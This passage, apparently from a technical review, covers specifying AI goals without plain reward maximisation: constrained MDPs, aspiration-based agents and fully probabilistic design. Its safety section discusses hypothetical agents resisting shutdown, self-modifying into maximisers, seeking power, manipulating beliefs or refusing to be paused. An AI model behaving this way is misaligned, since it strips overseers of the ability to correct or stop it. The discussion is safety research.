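The computer scientist Richard Sutton's reward hypothesis is that we can think of every goal as maximising the expected sum of a single reward signal. Szepesvári concludes that this is too limiting for problems with constraints on expected totals. Bowling and colleagues work out the exact conditions under which the hypothesis holds.

They assume that a goal is a preference relation over probability distributions of finite histories, where a history is a sequence of observations and actions. They also assume that one policy is at least as good as another if its histories are at least as good at every sufficiently long horizon. Under these assumptions, a reward that depends only on the latest observation and action can express the goal if and only if the preferences satisfy the four axioms and a fifth, temporal γ-indifference. The utility of a history that starts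 with step t and continues with h then has the form

u(t, h) = r(t) + γ(t) u(h)

Here r(t) is the reward for the step, and γ(t) is a discount between 0 and 1. Under the fifth axiom, putting the same step in front of two histories multiplies the strength of the preference between them by γ(t). The step may weaken or erase the preference but can't reverse it. Bowling and colleagues conclude that constrained problems do not always fit their definition of a goal, not that such problems refute the hypothesis.

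A reward can still guide learning if it changes during training. In a convex MDP, the agent minimises a convex function of how often it takes each action in each state. An example is (q − ½)², where q is the share of biographies about women. In general, no fixed reward on states and actions expresses such a goal. But a convex function equals the highest of its tangent lines at every point, and each tangent line corresponds to an ordinary reward. Learning then becomes a game in which one player chooses the policy and the other keeps changing the reward.

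In the biographies example, if q is the share of biographies so far that are about women, the slope of the penalty is 2q − 1, so a biography of a woman gets a reward of 1 − 2q. The reward is +0.2 when the share is 40% and −0.2 when it is 60%. At 50% it is zero, and every policy scores the same. The share averaged over all of training approaches one half, but a new agent given the final reward would have no reason to keep it there.

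### Is it irrational to prefer the mixture?

Economists and philosophers have argued about this since the 1960s, mostly in connection with fairness. Segal sets out the standard case in *Randomization and Fairness*. Two people need the same kidney, and each has a utility of 1 if they get it and 0 if they don't. John Harsanyi showed in 1955 that if individuals and society all maximise expected utility, and society favours whatever benefits someone and harms nobody, then society must maximise a weighted sum of individual utilities. With equal weights, giving the kidney to either person scores 1, and so does tossing a coin to decide. Peter Diamond objected in 1967 that the coin toss is better because it is fairer.

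Harsanyi replied that a lottery does not create equality, since one person still ends up with the kidney and the other without. Epstein and Segal gave Diamond's side a precise alternative by replacing independence with the condition that if two options are equally good, a 70/30 mix of them is as good as a 30/70 mix. They added a preference for tossing a coin between equally good options that affect people differently. The result is a quadratic measure of welfare. One example multiplies the two people's expected utilities, which gives ¼ for the coin toss and 0 for giving the kidney to either person outright.

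The main argument that such preferences are irrational is that someone who thinks a coin toss is better than giving the kidney to either person should want to toss again once the coin has landed. Bradley and Stefánsson, in *Fairness, Ambiguity and Dynamic Consistency*, answer that tossing again whenever the first person wins would leave that person with an overall chance of only a quarter. They also consider a harder case, in which a coin toss between two people has a small disadvantage that giving the good to a third person would avoid. Once the coin has landed, it seems better to give the good to the third person, so the decision-maker would abandon the plan. They reply that the two people benefited from having a fair chance, and that abandoning the plan would take away this benefit.

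This reply lets past chances affect present choices. Critics often assume that only what can still happen should matter, but the economist Mark Machina pointed out that this assumption is itself a version of the principle in dispute. *Betweenness Satisfying Preferences* (1990) calls his point "quite compelling". *Instrumental Rationality Without Separability* (2018) adds that if someone values a gamble's chances for their own sake, we can't show they are irrational by judging them on outcomes alone.

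These replies work for fairness, where people have a claim to a chance, but they are less relevant to variety. A reader who wants a varied collection of biographies cares about which biographies it contains, and gains nothing from a missing one having had a 50% chance of being written.

### Making the whole collection the outcome

A preference for variety translates better into a utility function if we treat a collection of ten biographies as one outcome and give it a utility of −(s − ½)², where s is the share of the collection that is about women. A five-five split is then best, and the preference satisfies all four axioms. The critics are therefore right that this preference was always a utility function over groups.

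But this utility function doesn't say the same thing as the moment constraint. Three policies all have an expected share of one half:

| Policy | Expected share | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|
| Exactly five of ten about women | 0.5 | 0 |
| A separate coin toss for each biography | 0.5 | −0.025 |
| One coin toss for all ten | 0.5 | −0.25 |

The moment constraint accepts all three policies, including the one that always produces a one-sided collection. The new utility function ranks them, and the highest-ranked policy has no randomness in the share. If the designer wanted variety, the utility function is more accurate, and the original constraint left out that preference.

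It also takes more work to specify, because the designer must choose the size of the collection and how quickly the penalty grows. The reward for one biography depends on the earlier ones, since after a biography of a woman the next should be of a man, and vice versa. This reversal breaks the fifth axiom. Bowling and colleagues note that the first four axioms alone still guarantee that a reward function exists, though it may depend on the entire history. Here the agent needs to remember only two counts. But a thousand copies of the program writing at once would have to share those counts, whereas tossing a separate coin for each biography requires no memory or communication.

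Enlarging the outcome doesn't help in the kidney case, because there is only one kidney to give and the disagreement is about chances. Bradley and Stefánsson mention including the chances in the outcome, so that "received after a fair toss" differs from "received outright", but leave open whether to do this or give up the independence axiom. The redescription makes the preference formally consistent with expected utility, but it also makes the axiom almost empty. Mixing two gambles changes everyone's chances, and so changes the outcomes themselves, which leaves little for independence to apply to. The designer would also have to assign a utility to every possible set of chances, when they only wanted to say that the chances should be equal.

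## How can an agent meet the constraints over many steps?

In the earlier examples, the courier robot made one decision per delivery. Most agents make a series of decisions, and each affects which situations come later. Suppose the robot has to deliver across a river. It first chooses a crossing, and on the far side it chooses between a quick street and a slow one. The ferry lands at the north or the south pier with equal probability, and the robot can't influence which.

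| Crossing | Minutes to cross | Quick or slow street (minutes) | Possible mean totals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tunnel | 6 | 4 or 6 | 10 to 12 |
| Ferry | 8 | North pier: 2 or 6; south pier: 10 or 22 | 14 to 22 |
| Ring road | 10 | 10 or 20 | 20 to 30 |

The designer again wants a mean of 16 minutes.

### Counting visits

The mean time is a sum over everything the robot might do:

E[total] = Σ d(s, a) f(s, a)

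Here d(s, a) is the average number of times per delivery that the robot takes action a in situation s, and f(s, a) is the number of minutes this adds each time. The minutes are fixed, so the expected total is linear in the frequencies. The same is true of any other feature that adds up over the steps, such as tolls. For agents that never stop, *Operator Splitting for Convex Constrained Markov Decision Processes* uses discounted frequencies, in which an action taken t steps from now counts in proportion to γᵗ for some γ below 1.

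How often the agent makes earlier choices constrains how often it makes later ones. For example, a robot that takes the ferry on half of its deliveries must choose a street at the north pier on exactly a quarter of all deliveries. These conditions are linear equations, and no frequency can be negative, so the possible frequencies form a polytope, a convex set with flat sides. The totals are linear in the frequencies, so the attainable vectors of totals also form a polytope.

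Averaging two policies' action probabilities does not generally average their mean delivery times. Suppose one policy always uses the ferry and then the slow street, with a mean of 22 minutes, and another always uses the tunnel and then the quick street, with a mean of 10. If the robot tosses a coin before each delivery to choose a policy, its mean is 16 minutes. If it instead averages the two policies' probabilities at every decision, its mean is 14.5 minutes, because it sometimes takes the quick street after the ferry.

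Averaging the frequencies does give 16. Dividing the averaged frequency of each action by the total for its situation turns the frequencies back into a policy. Under this policy, the robot tosses a coin at the river, takes the quick street after the tunnel and takes the slow street after the ferry.

A designer who knows all the transition probabilities can therefore search for frequencies directly. If the constraints are linear, this is a linear program, which standard software can solve. The program has one unknown for each pair of state and action, so solving it becomes slow when there are many pairs.

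### A game over the largest violation

In 2019, Miryoosefi and colleagues published an early method that works without known transition probabilities and accepts any convex constraint. It uses the same kind of game as the biographies example, with the distance to the target set as the penalty. If the courier's mean is m, this distance is

|m − 16| = max λ(m − 16), with λ between −1 and 1

One player picks λ to make this number large, and the other picks a policy to make it small. With several features, λ is a vector that points in the direction in which the totals violate the constraints.

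In each round, the current λ defines an ordinary reward, −λ·z, where z is the vector of features at each step. A standard reinforcement learning algorithm finds a good policy for that reward. The first player then measures the policy's totals and moves λ towards the constraints the policy violates. After T rounds, the agent keeps all T policies. At the start of each episode, it picks one at random and follows it to the end.

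For the courier, a positive λ means that deliveries are too slow. Faster deliveries then earn more reward, and the best policy is to take the tunnel and the quick street, which takes 10 minutes. When λ is negative, slower deliveries earn more, and the best policy is to take the ring road and the slow street, which takes 30 minutes. The average reaches 16 minutes when the first policy makes up 70% of the collection. Although the final behaviour doesn't maximise anything, each policy in the collection either maximises or minimises delivery time, and the robot never takes the ferry.

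Miryoosefi and colleagues also describe a variant that is less likely to produce extreme policies. When the aim is only to satisfy the constraints, the learner can stop at any policy that doesn't violate them in the direction λ. For example, if deliveries are too slow, it can stop at any policy with a mean delivery time of 16 minutes or less.

The guarantee takes its simplest form when the target set is a cone, which means that it contains every sum and every nonnegative multiple of its points:

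distance ≤ smallest possible distance + (B/(1 − γ) + ε₁)/√T + ε₀ + 2ε₁

B is the largest possible length of the feature vector at one step, ε₀ is how far the learner falls short of the best reward, and ε₁ is the error in measuring a policy's totals. Adding a coordinate extends the result to any closed and bounded convex set, with larger constants. If B is 1 and γ is 0.99, totals can be as large as 100. It then takes 10,000 rounds to bring the √T term down to about 1, and 40,000 to bring it down to about 0.5. More rounds do not reduce ε₀ or ε₁. Each round may require training a policy, so the researchers store old policies and reuse them whenever one is good enough for the new λ.

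In a test of the algorithm, called ApproPO, a Mars rover had to reach a goal on a small grid without hitting rocks. One move in twenty was random, and the discounted probability of hitting a rock had to be at most 0.2. The baseline was reward constrained policy optimisation (RCPO), which adjusts multipliers while it learns and maximises reward within the limits. Instead of maximising reward, ApproPO treated it as another constraint and had to reach at least −0.17, slightly below what RCPO achieved. In a second version, the rover also had to spread its visits almost evenly over one half of the grid, a constraint that RCPO cannot enforce.

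Over 25 runs, both versions of ApproPO met the safety limit and came close to RCPO's reward after about 8,000 steps of experience, roughly as many as RCPO needed. The second version also visited a wider range of squares. So on this one easy task, the more general constraints had little effect on reward or learning speed. However, the researchers set the reward threshold using RCPO's result and call the comparison preliminary.

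### What a later solver adds

A collection of policies is awkward to use. If each one is a neural network, averaging their parameters does not average their behaviour, so the agent has to store many networks. *Operator Splitting*, from December 2024, avoids the need for a collection in problems with known transition probabilities and a finite number of states. It alternates between two operations on the table of frequencies. The first lowers the cost while keeping the table consistent with the transition probabilities, with a penalty for moving far from the current table. The second moves the table to the nearest point that satisfies the constraints. The penalty makes the tables converge, so the last one gives a single policy that solves the problem.

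On random problems with 5,000 states, 10 actions and 10 linear constraints, where each action could lead to half of the states, the new method took 10.6 seconds on a laptop. A method that adjusts multipliers took 86 seconds, and the commercial solver Gurobi took 757 seconds. But Gurobi found slightly better solutions and was faster on problems with only 100 states. With a constraint on the distance to a demonstrator's frequencies, the new method took about 10 seconds and a general convex solver took 985 seconds, while Gurobi ran out of memory.

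When no policy meets the constraints, the method still finds the smallest shift that would make them feasible, and its frequencies approach the closest ones that the environment allows. The closest policy may be strange, though. In one test, an agent had to cross a grid of 625 squares quickly while almost never hitting an obstacle, which was impossible. The resulting policy seemed to choose at random between reaching the destination by a path that was not safe enough and wandering around a safe area without arriving. A designer might have preferred either a slower trip or a slightly riskier one, but the distance between frequencies doesn't capture that preference.

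### Handing the target on from step to step

In the method of Dima and colleagues (2024, corrected in 2025), the agent plans with a known model and updates its target, or aspiration, as it acts. It first works backwards from the end of the task to find the feasibility set of each state and action, which contains all the expected totals still attainable from there. The table's last column shows these ranges for the courier, and the range for the starting point is 10 to 30 minutes. The agent then uses its aspiration for the current state to set one for the action, and uses that to set one for the next state.

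Suppose the aspiration is a mean between 14 and 18 minutes. The robot may first pick any crossing as a candidate, say the ring road. A mean of 14 to 18 is impossible there, so the algorithm shifts the interval up until it fits, to 20–24. It then needs a candidate on the other side, such as the tunnel. The tunnel's range is only two minutes wide, so the algorithm shrinks the interval as well as shifting it, to 10–12. If p is the probability of the ring road, the mixture must stay within the original aspiration at both ends:

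20p + 10(1 − p) ≥ 14 and 24p + 12(1 − p) ≤ 18

This allows any p from 0.4 to 0.5. The algorithm makes the freely chosen candidate as likely as possible, so p is 0.5. The robot tosses a coin and remembers the interval for the crossing it takes.

If the robot had picked the ferry, the aspiration of 14–18 would already fit within the ferry's range of 14 to 22, and no mixing would be necessary. But the robot doesn't choose the pier, so the aspirations for the two piers have to average out correctly. The middle of the aspiration, 16, lies a quarter of the way along the ferry's range. The algorithm therefore takes the point a quarter of the way along each pier's range, which is 3 minutes for the north pier and 13 for the south.

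Around each of these points it places a copy of the original interval, two minutes to either side. At the south pier this gives 11–15, which fits. At the north pier it gives 1–5, but the quick street takes 2 minutes, so the lower end is too low and the interval shrinks to 2–4. Adding the eight-minute crossing to the average of the two intervals gives a mean between 14.5 and 17.5 minutes, which is within the aspiration.

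A simpler rule would subtract the time already used from the target, but *Aspiration-based Q-Learning*, which describes earlier experiments on the same idea, explains that the remainder may be impossible to achieve. If the target were exactly 15 minutes, the robot would have 7 minutes left when it got off the ferry at either pier. The slowest street from the north pier takes only 6 minutes, and the quickest from the south pier takes 10. Even if the robot took these streets, the mean for the whole trip would be 16 minutes.

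The proportional rule always meets the target, but it can make delivery times uneven. With an aspiration of exactly 16 minutes, it sets target totals of 11 minutes via the north pier and 21 via the south. The robot could instead take the slow street in the north and the quick one in the south, which gives totals of 14 and 18 minutes and the same mean.

### Several features at once

With d features, the feasibility sets are polytopes in d dimensions and can have a huge number of corners. Dima and colleagues replace each polytope with a simplex, which has only d + 1 corners (a triangle for two features, a tetrahedron for three). Each corner represents the expected totals of one reference policy, so the agent only has to store those policies' totals for each state and action. The algorithm shifts and shrinks aspirations inside the simplices as it does with intervals. The simplices leave out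 some attainable totals, which gives the agent less choice.

The reference policies can all be deterministic. Dima and colleagues prove that the whole feasibility set consists of mixtures of deterministic policies, so there are always d + 1 such policies whose totals surround an attainable target. To find these policies, the algorithm picks a direction and plans a policy whose totals lie roughly in that direction from the target. If the totals found so far do not surround the target, it plans another policy on the opposite side.

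Shrinking an aspiration early gives the agent more freedom in its next choice but less in later ones. If the algorithm halved the courier's interval before fitting it to the two crossings, the ring road would get 20–22 and the tunnel 10–12, and the robot could take the ring road 60% of the time instead of 50%. One schedule shrinks the aspiration's volume steadily until it is a single point at the end. The supplement to the paper describes an alternative, clipping, which cuts off whatever does not fit. At the north pier this would leave 2–5 instead of 2–4. But with several features, clipping adds new faces to the aspiration at each step, which may make the calculations much slower.

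The preparation time is proportional to the number of possible transitions. After that, the time to choose an action doesn't depend on the number of other states. It is proportional to the number of actions and, for aspirations shaped like a simplex, to the fourth power of the number of features.

Dima and colleagues could not prove how many policies the search for a simplex has to try. They tested the search on random environments with ten steps, two actions per step and two possible results of each action, running 1,000 simulations for each number of features from one to eight. The average number of tries was always below 2d + 1 for d features, so below 17 for eight features. They conjecture that the number grows linearly in general, whereas the game of Miryoosefi and colleagues appears to need up to about 1/ε² learning passes for an error of ε. The target in the tests was 5 for every feature,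 which is near the middle of the possible totals. A target near the edge may take more tries.

The method assumes that the environment is acyclic, so the agent can never return to a state it has left. But a robot can return to the same street corner. The usual solution is to make the time part of the state, so that the corner at noon and the corner at one o'clock are different states. This works for tasks with a deadline, but it greatly increases the number of states. The guarantee also depends on correct transition probabilities. If the ferry lands at the south pier more often than the model predicts, the mean will be too high.

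*Aspiration-based Q-Learning* reports that agents that learned the necessary quantities from experience did well on simple repeated choices between options with noisy rewards, but fell short in more complex settings. An ordinary learner only has to rank the best action first, but an agent that rescales its aspiration needs accurate estimates of how much it can still achieve. Early in training these estimates were too low, so the agents chose reward-maximising actions at the start of each episode and overshot their targets. Later in training they compensated by avoiding reward near the end of the episode. The early behaviour is a problem for a designer who wants an agent that doesn't maximise, even while its estimates are still improving.

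### Using the remaining freedom

The first candidate can be any action, so the safety criteria apply to this choice. Besides low variance in the totals, Dima and colleagues suggest staying close to a default policy, measured by KL divergence.

A less familiar criterion is the disordering potential, which measures how unpredictable the agent could make the future from a given state if it malfunctioned or tried to. Formally it is the largest Shannon entropy that any policy could give to the sequence of future states. The agent can compute it backwards from the end:

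H(s) = ln Σ exp(H(s, a))

H(s, a) is the entropy that remains after action a, including any randomness in the environment. After the tunnel or the ring road, the courier has two possible streets, so H(s, a) is ln 2, or 0.69 nats. After the ferry there are two piers with two streets each, which gives ln 4, or 1.39 nats.

The ferry is worse by this criterion but better for keeping variance low. A robot that takes the ferry can average 16 minutes with totals of 14 and 18, a variance of 4 square minutes. Without the ferry, the lowest variance it can achieve at that average is 16, from an even mix of 12 and 20. The designer therefore still has to weigh the criteria against each other, which is the kind of judgement that moment constraints were supposed to reduce.

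Dima and colleagues recommend against minimising any of these criteria outright, because that would bring back the problems of optimisation. Instead, they make a candidate's probability proportional to exp(−β Σ αⱼ gⱼ(a)), where gⱼ are the criteria, αⱼ their weights and β the strength of the preference. If disordering potential is the only criterion and β is 1, the ferry is the first candidate 20% of the time and each of the other two crossings 40%. If β is 5, the ferry is first about 1.5% of the time.

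### The case against maximisation

The paper is by four members of SatisfIA, a project on agents that don't maximise, led by the mathematician Jobst Heitzig. They argue mainly that a designer's objective is never quite right, and that the harder an agent optimises it, the more it exploits the errors. They would tell a powerful climate-managing system to keep warming between zero and two degrees without lowering global GDP, rather than to maximise some function of temperature and GDP. Such a goal is usually easier to meet, which leaves room for the safety criteria.

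An aspiration also differs from satisficing, where the agent looks for any option that reaches a threshold. *Aspiration-based Q-Learning* cites a warning by the researcher Stuart Armstrong that a satisficer able to modify itself could easily reach its threshold by turning into a maximiser. If the goal is a mean of exactly ten apples, a maximiser would overshoot it.

This argument covers only the feature in the target, so the agent may still do extreme things that no feature measures. One commenter on the Alignment Forum, a site for research on AI safety, described an agent that wants only a few trillion paperclips. People might shut it down before it finished, so it would still have a reason to stop them. Heitzig agreed that conflicting goals are a severe problem and answered that the system should reject such a task, perhaps with a human jury approving the plans of the most powerful systems.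 He described aspirations as possibly necessary for safety but not a complete plan. Heitzig thus concedes the main point, because the protection in this case would come from the jury or the rule for rejecting tasks.

Another commenter asked whether a very capable agent would go to unreasonable lengths to make sure it hit its target. The reply was that the agent cares about its average over many trials, not the probability of hitting the number exactly. This is correct for a target on the mean. If an agent already expects ten apples on average, it gains nothing by guarding the orchard to make sure it gets ten.

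The worry returns if the designer adds a strong preference for low variance, because the agent then has a reason to remove every source of surprise, including people who might interfere. It also returns if the target is extreme. An agent that must succeed with a probability of 0.9999 may have to do nearly everything a maximiser would. Dima and colleagues allow required probabilities strictly between 0 and 1, so a designer can still choose one very close to 1.

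Researchers also disagree about how much protection random choice gives. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) lists satisficers among the ways to limit how hard an AI system optimises, along with quantilizers, which choose at random among the top few per cent of actions. Dima and colleagues likewise suggest that choosing at random among adequate actions is useful, since a random action is unlikely to be special in a harmful way. But Alex Turner, another safety researcher, has argued that satisficers and quantilizers also tend to seek power. Heitzig understands his argument to be that if most plans that reach a goal involve gaining power, a random choice will probably select one of them.

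Heitzig accepted this for satisficers and quantilizers, and added that harmful plans may not be rare enough for random choice to avoid them. He doubted that it applies to his own agents, which use explicit safety criteria. Their safety then depends mainly on how good those criteria are, and in particular on whether they can detect that an agent is gaining power. Heitzig said the group was studying ways to measure this, but that the measures were difficult to compute in complex environments.

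### From safety criterion to objective

Heitzig's more recent project is based on human power. *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (2025) measures each person's power by combining their probabilities of reaching many possible goals. It then adds up power across people and over time, with extra weight on equality and on protecting anyone's last bit of power. The agent maximises the result softly, so it is more likely to choose better actions but not certain to choose the best one.

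This approach does not require the designer to know what people want. But it gives the agent an objective that it always has reason to increase, which the aspiration-based work set out to avoid. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026) finds that softly maximising a measure of human power creates many desirable incentives, but also some that may be less desirable. The agent might manipulate people's beliefs, shift power from some people to others, or sometimes refuse to be paused. Giving the agent an aspiration for human power instead would remove the incentive to keep increasing it, but the designer would then have to specify how much power people should have.

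## How can a vague wish be turned into a full target distribution?

So far, the designer has been able to give a number, such as 16 minutes or one half. People often want something less definite, such as a house that stays comfortably warm, preferably without much heating. Fully probabilistic design turns such a wish into an ideal distribution, which gives a probability to every possible course of behaviour. The agent then chooses its policy so that the actual probabilities are as close as possible to the ideal ones. The control theorist Miroslav Kárný introduced this method in 1996 and developed it in Prague with Tatiana Guy and others.

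### Actual and ideal behaviour

A course of behaviour is a sequence of states and actions. The policy gives π(a|s), the probability of action a in state s, and the environment determines p(s′|s, a), the probability that state s′ comes next. Multiplying these probabilities over all steps gives the probability of the whole course.

The ideal distribution has the same two parts. One part, π\*(a|s), is how the user would like the agent to choose, and the other, p\*(s′|s, a), is how the user would like the environment to respond. Desirable courses get a high ideal probability, undesirable ones a low probability, and forbidden ones zero. In *Similarity-based transfer learning of decision policies* (2020), this distribution takes the place of a reward function. The agent minimises

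KL(P‖P\*) = Σ P(b) ln(P(b) / P\*(b))

Here b is a course of behaviour, P(b) is its actual probability, and P\*(b) is its ideal probability. The ideal replaces the default of minimum-KL selection. The agent falls short of the ideal because it can change its own policy but not how the environment responds.

Minimising this divergence is the same as maximising the expected value of ln P\*(b) plus the entropy of the behaviour. The logarithm of the ideal probability therefore works like a utility, while the entropy term rewards unpredictability. Kárný and Siváková state in *Agent's Feedback in Preference Elicitation* that the framework is a dense extension of ordinary Bayesian decision making, so it can approximate any expected-utility problem arbitrarily closely.

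### Planning backwards

The divergence of a whole course is the expected sum of the divergences at its steps, so the agent can plan from the last step back to the first. It keeps a number h(s) for each state, which is 1 at the end. For each earlier step it computes

c(s, a) = Σ p(s′|s, a) ln( p(s′|s, a) / (p\*(s′|s, a) h(s′)) )

h(s) = Σ π\*(a|s) exp(−c(s, a))

π(a|s) = π\*(a|s) exp(−c(s, a)) / h(s)

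The function c(s, a) is the divergence between the actual and ideal results of an action, plus the smallest divergence the agent can expect afterwards. The last line is the optimal decision rule, which lowers the ideal rule's probability of actions with a high c(s, a). The smallest possible divergence for the whole course is −ln h at the starting state.

Suppose a courier has one parcel to deliver. It has a 90% chance of arriving on time by the main road and a 50% chance by the back road. The user wants 90% of parcels to be on time and doesn't care which road the courier takes, so the designer sets the ideal probability of arriving on time at 90% for both roads and the ideal probability of choosing each road at one half. The main road then has a penalty of 0 and the back road a penalty of 0.511. Since exp(−0.511) is 0.6, the courier chooses the main road and the back road in the ratio 1 to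 0.6, and so takes the main road 62.5% of the time. If a late parcel also made the next delivery harder, so that h was 0.5 after a late delivery and 1 after a punctual one, the main road's share would rise to 69%.

With a single delivery, the parcel has only a 75% chance of arriving on time, although the courier could reach 90% by always taking the main road. The even split between the roads was meant to express indifference, but the courier treats it as a wish. Kárný and Guy, in *Sharing of knowledge and preferences among imperfect Bayesian decision makers*, instead use a "leave-to-the-fate" option, which sets the ideal rule equal to whatever rule the agent adopts. The two rules then cancel in the divergence, so the courier always takes the main road.

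The agent also treats the 90% as a figure to match, not as a minimum. A third road that always got the parcel there on time would have a penalty of 0.105, so a courier with equal ideal probabilities for the roads would use it less often than the main road.

The recursion works because the KL divergence adds up over steps. Kungurtsev and Russo (2026), in *Towards Tsallis Fully Probabilistic Design*, replace it with the Tsallis divergence, which has an adjustable parameter and includes the KL divergence as a limiting case. They have in mind systems where extreme events are common, such as financial markets and the climate. But the Tsallis divergence over two steps also includes the product of their separate divergences. The best action at one step therefore depends on how far behaviour departs from the ideal at the other steps, so a single backward pass is not enough. Kungurtsev and Russo repeat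 the pass, each time fixing some terms at their values from the previous round. In an earlier version, they claimed to prove that this converges to a solution, but they later found that the proof was wrong. It is still open whether a solution always exists, and they report no experiments.

### Completing a partial wish

Few users could give a probability for every course of behaviour. Kárný (2013), in *Automated Preference Elicitation for Decision Making*, notes that people can usually only compare options in pairs, and that experts may have no opinion about some behaviour. Users can more easily name desirable values for each attribute separately, such as "on time" and "cheap" for a delivery. Kárný considered several ways to combine such wishes into an ideal and rejected two of them.

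One was to find the best decision for each attribute and combine the resulting probabilities. The ideal might then have the punctuality of one decision and the price of another, which no single decision can achieve. The other was to choose the decision most likely to fulfil all the wishes together. Suppose these are the options for a delivery:

| | On time and cheap | Only on time | Only cheap | Neither |
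|---|---|---|---|---|
| Van | 40% | 5% | 5% | 50% |
| Bicycle | 30% | 30% | 30% | 10% |

The van is more likely to fulfil both wishes together, but its deliveries are on time only 45% of the time and cheap only 45% of the time. The bicycle fulfils each wish 60% of the time. Kárný therefore maximised a weighted sum of the probabilities of fulfilling each wish, which favours the bicycle if the weights are equal. He set the ideal distribution of each attribute to the one the chosen decision would produce, then filled in the rest of the target distribution by minimum-KL selection, with an estimate of the best achievable behaviour as the base.

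Kárný and Guy (2019), in *Preference Elicitation within Framework of Fully Probabilistic Design of Decision Strategies*, proposed a more general principle. An incomplete wish leaves a set of possible ideals. The agent adopts the one it can approach most closely, meaning the one for which the smallest divergence achievable by any policy is lowest.

### Does this add wishes of its own?

Kárný and Siváková write that the principle "adds no extra wishes or constraints" to those already expressed. For the courier who must average 16 minutes, any mix of routes with that mean satisfies the wish, so it can serve as its own ideal with a divergence of zero. The principle therefore adds no preference between (0.4, 0.6, 0) and (0.7, 0, 0.3), and the courier can't use it to choose between them.

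Vaguer wishes are more of a problem. Suppose the user in the other town asks for parcels to be punctual at least half the time. A courier who always takes the back road achieves exactly 50%, so this policy too has a divergence of zero, although the user would surely prefer 90%. If the agent can exactly match an undemanding ideal in the set, a more demanding ideal cannot give a lower divergence. The principle is neutral only if users want no more than they literally asked for.

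Kárný and Siváková add the ambition separately. In their standard case, the user names some wished-for states and actions, and the agent interprets this as a wish to make them as probable as possible. Each action gets a score:

ρ(s, a) = (probability that the next state is a wished-for one) + w·g(a)

Here g(a) is 1 for a wished-for action and 0 for any other, and w is the weight of the wish about actions relative to the wish about states. Among the possible ideals, they choose the one whose decision rule has the highest expected score. Another parameter, ν, limits how strongly this rule can concentrate on the best actions. Without that limit, the rule would put all its probability on a single action, and the agent would stop learning what the other actions do.

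Putting their solution into the optimal decision rule makes π(a|s) proportional to ρ(s, a) raised to the power ν + 1. Suppose w is 0, one action has a 40% chance of leading to a wished-for state, and another has a 20% chance. The agent then picks the better action 4 times as often as the other if ν is 1, and 64 times as often if ν is 5.

The h terms have dropped out because they contribute equally to every action in a state. The agent looks only one step ahead, however long its planning horizon. Bringing a wished-for state closer doesn't count in an action's favor unless the action might reach that state immediately.

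Kárný and Siváková obtain the ideal results of each action by distorting its actual results, and the distortion depends only on how probable each next state is. Oddly, two equally probable next states get the same ideal probability even if the user wants one and not the other. The wish affects behaviour only through the score. Siváková and Kárný remark in *Experiments with the User’s Feedback in Preference Elicitation* that this score plays the role of a reward. The finished ideal therefore contains values of w and ν that the user never stated.

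### Tuning by school marks

Users may not know which w and ν they want until they have seen the results, so Kárný and Siváková let them mark the agent's behaviour every ten steps, from 1 (best) to 5. A second copy of the algorithm treats the mark as a state and 1 as the desired state. Its actions raise or lower w and ν by a small amount or leave them unchanged. The second copy has the same parameters, so this could lead to an infinite regress. Kárný and Siváková prevent it by setting w to zero in the second copy, using the same ν in both, and choosing the step sizes by hand.

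They tried this on a simulated system with 15 states and 7 actions. The agent had to learn about the system while controlling it. The user wanted state 7 and, in all runs but one, action 4 as well. Action 4 had a cost of 0, and the others cost 1, 2 or 3 depending on how far they were from it. Each run lasted 500 steps, so choosing actions uniformly at random would have cost about 857 on average.

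| Run | Price of actions |
|---|---|
| No wish about actions (w = 0) | 576 |
| Wish for action 4, w = 0.3 | 134 |
| Wish for action 4, w = 10 | 0 |
| Wish for action 4, first user's marks | 350 |
| Wish for action 4, second user's marks | 610 |

State 7 was the most common state when there was no wish about actions, and it became rarer as w rose. With w = 10, the agent used only action 4 and spent more time in state 8. Kárný and Siváková warn that this is dangerous because the agent stops exploring. They saw the same behaviour whenever w was 1 or more, because action 4 then scores at least as high as an action that is certain to lead to state 7.

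The first user marked consistently, paid less than the second and reached state 7 more often. The second user gave a different mark almost every time and paid more than when there was no wish about actions. The experiment had only two users and one run each, so it shows that the marks matter but not how well the method usually works. The fixed weight of 0.3 gave the cheapest reasonable compromise, but an expert would have to find that weight.

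In 2023, Siváková and Kárný published a follow-up that simulated a heating system for 800 steps per run. They restricted w to between 0 and 1 and also penalized distance from the wished-for state. Users wanted state 8 in all the runs below and action 4 in all but the first, which had no wish about actions.

| Run | Steps in state 8 | Steps with action 4 | Total price |
|---|---|---|---|
| w = 0, ν = 1 | 440 | 170 | 1,456 |
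| w = 0.3, ν = 1 | 335 | 698 | 656 |
| First user's marks | 403 | 614 | 684 |
| Second user's marks | 386 | 692 | 639 |

Here both users came within 5% of the total price for w = 0.3 and reached state 8 more often, without needing to know any of the theory.

State 6 was harder to reach. With ν = 1 it was rare even when there was no wish about actions, and became more common when the researchers raised ν to 5. The first user's marks kept ν mostly between 2 and 5, and state 6 became the most common. The second user marked strictly, and the algorithm responded to the poor marks by exploring more. This lowered ν to 0.1 and made the results worse, which Siváková and Kárný call a "dead end". At that value, if one action is twice as likely as another to lead to state 6, the agent picks it only about twice as often. The user presumably gave low marks to get more of state 6, but the algorithm could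 not distinguish this from a request to try something else.

### Goals in active inference

Active inference, a theory from neuroscience that engineers also use to build agents, likewise describes goals as distributions. The agent predicts which states each plan would lead to, and the plan's risk is the KL divergence between this predicted distribution and a preference distribution over states. The agent favours plans that have low risk and plans that would help it learn about its environment.

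Torresan, Kanai and Baltieri (2025), in *Prior preferences in active inference agents*, compared four ways of writing the preference distribution. Their agents had to cross a nine-square grid from one corner to the opposite one, which took four moves. A hard preference puts nearly all the probability on one square, whereas a soft one spreads it according to distance from that square. Either kind can be used with goal shaping, which gives the agent a different distribution for each step, so the designer in effect lays out a route. They trained ten agents of each kind for 200 episodes.

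With hard preferences and shaping, every agent reached the goal from episode 8 onwards. With soft preferences and shaping, some agents still failed occasionally after the main learning phase. Without shaping, success rates dropped sharply around episode 50 and then recovered, with at least 60% of the agents succeeding in most episodes. The soft-preference agents were at the goal 15% of the time and the hard-preference agents 14.2%. With ten agents each, that difference is too small to mean much. The agents without shaping learned more about the grid and found all six shortest routes. Torresan and colleagues suggest that this could help if a route were blocked, but they did not test it.

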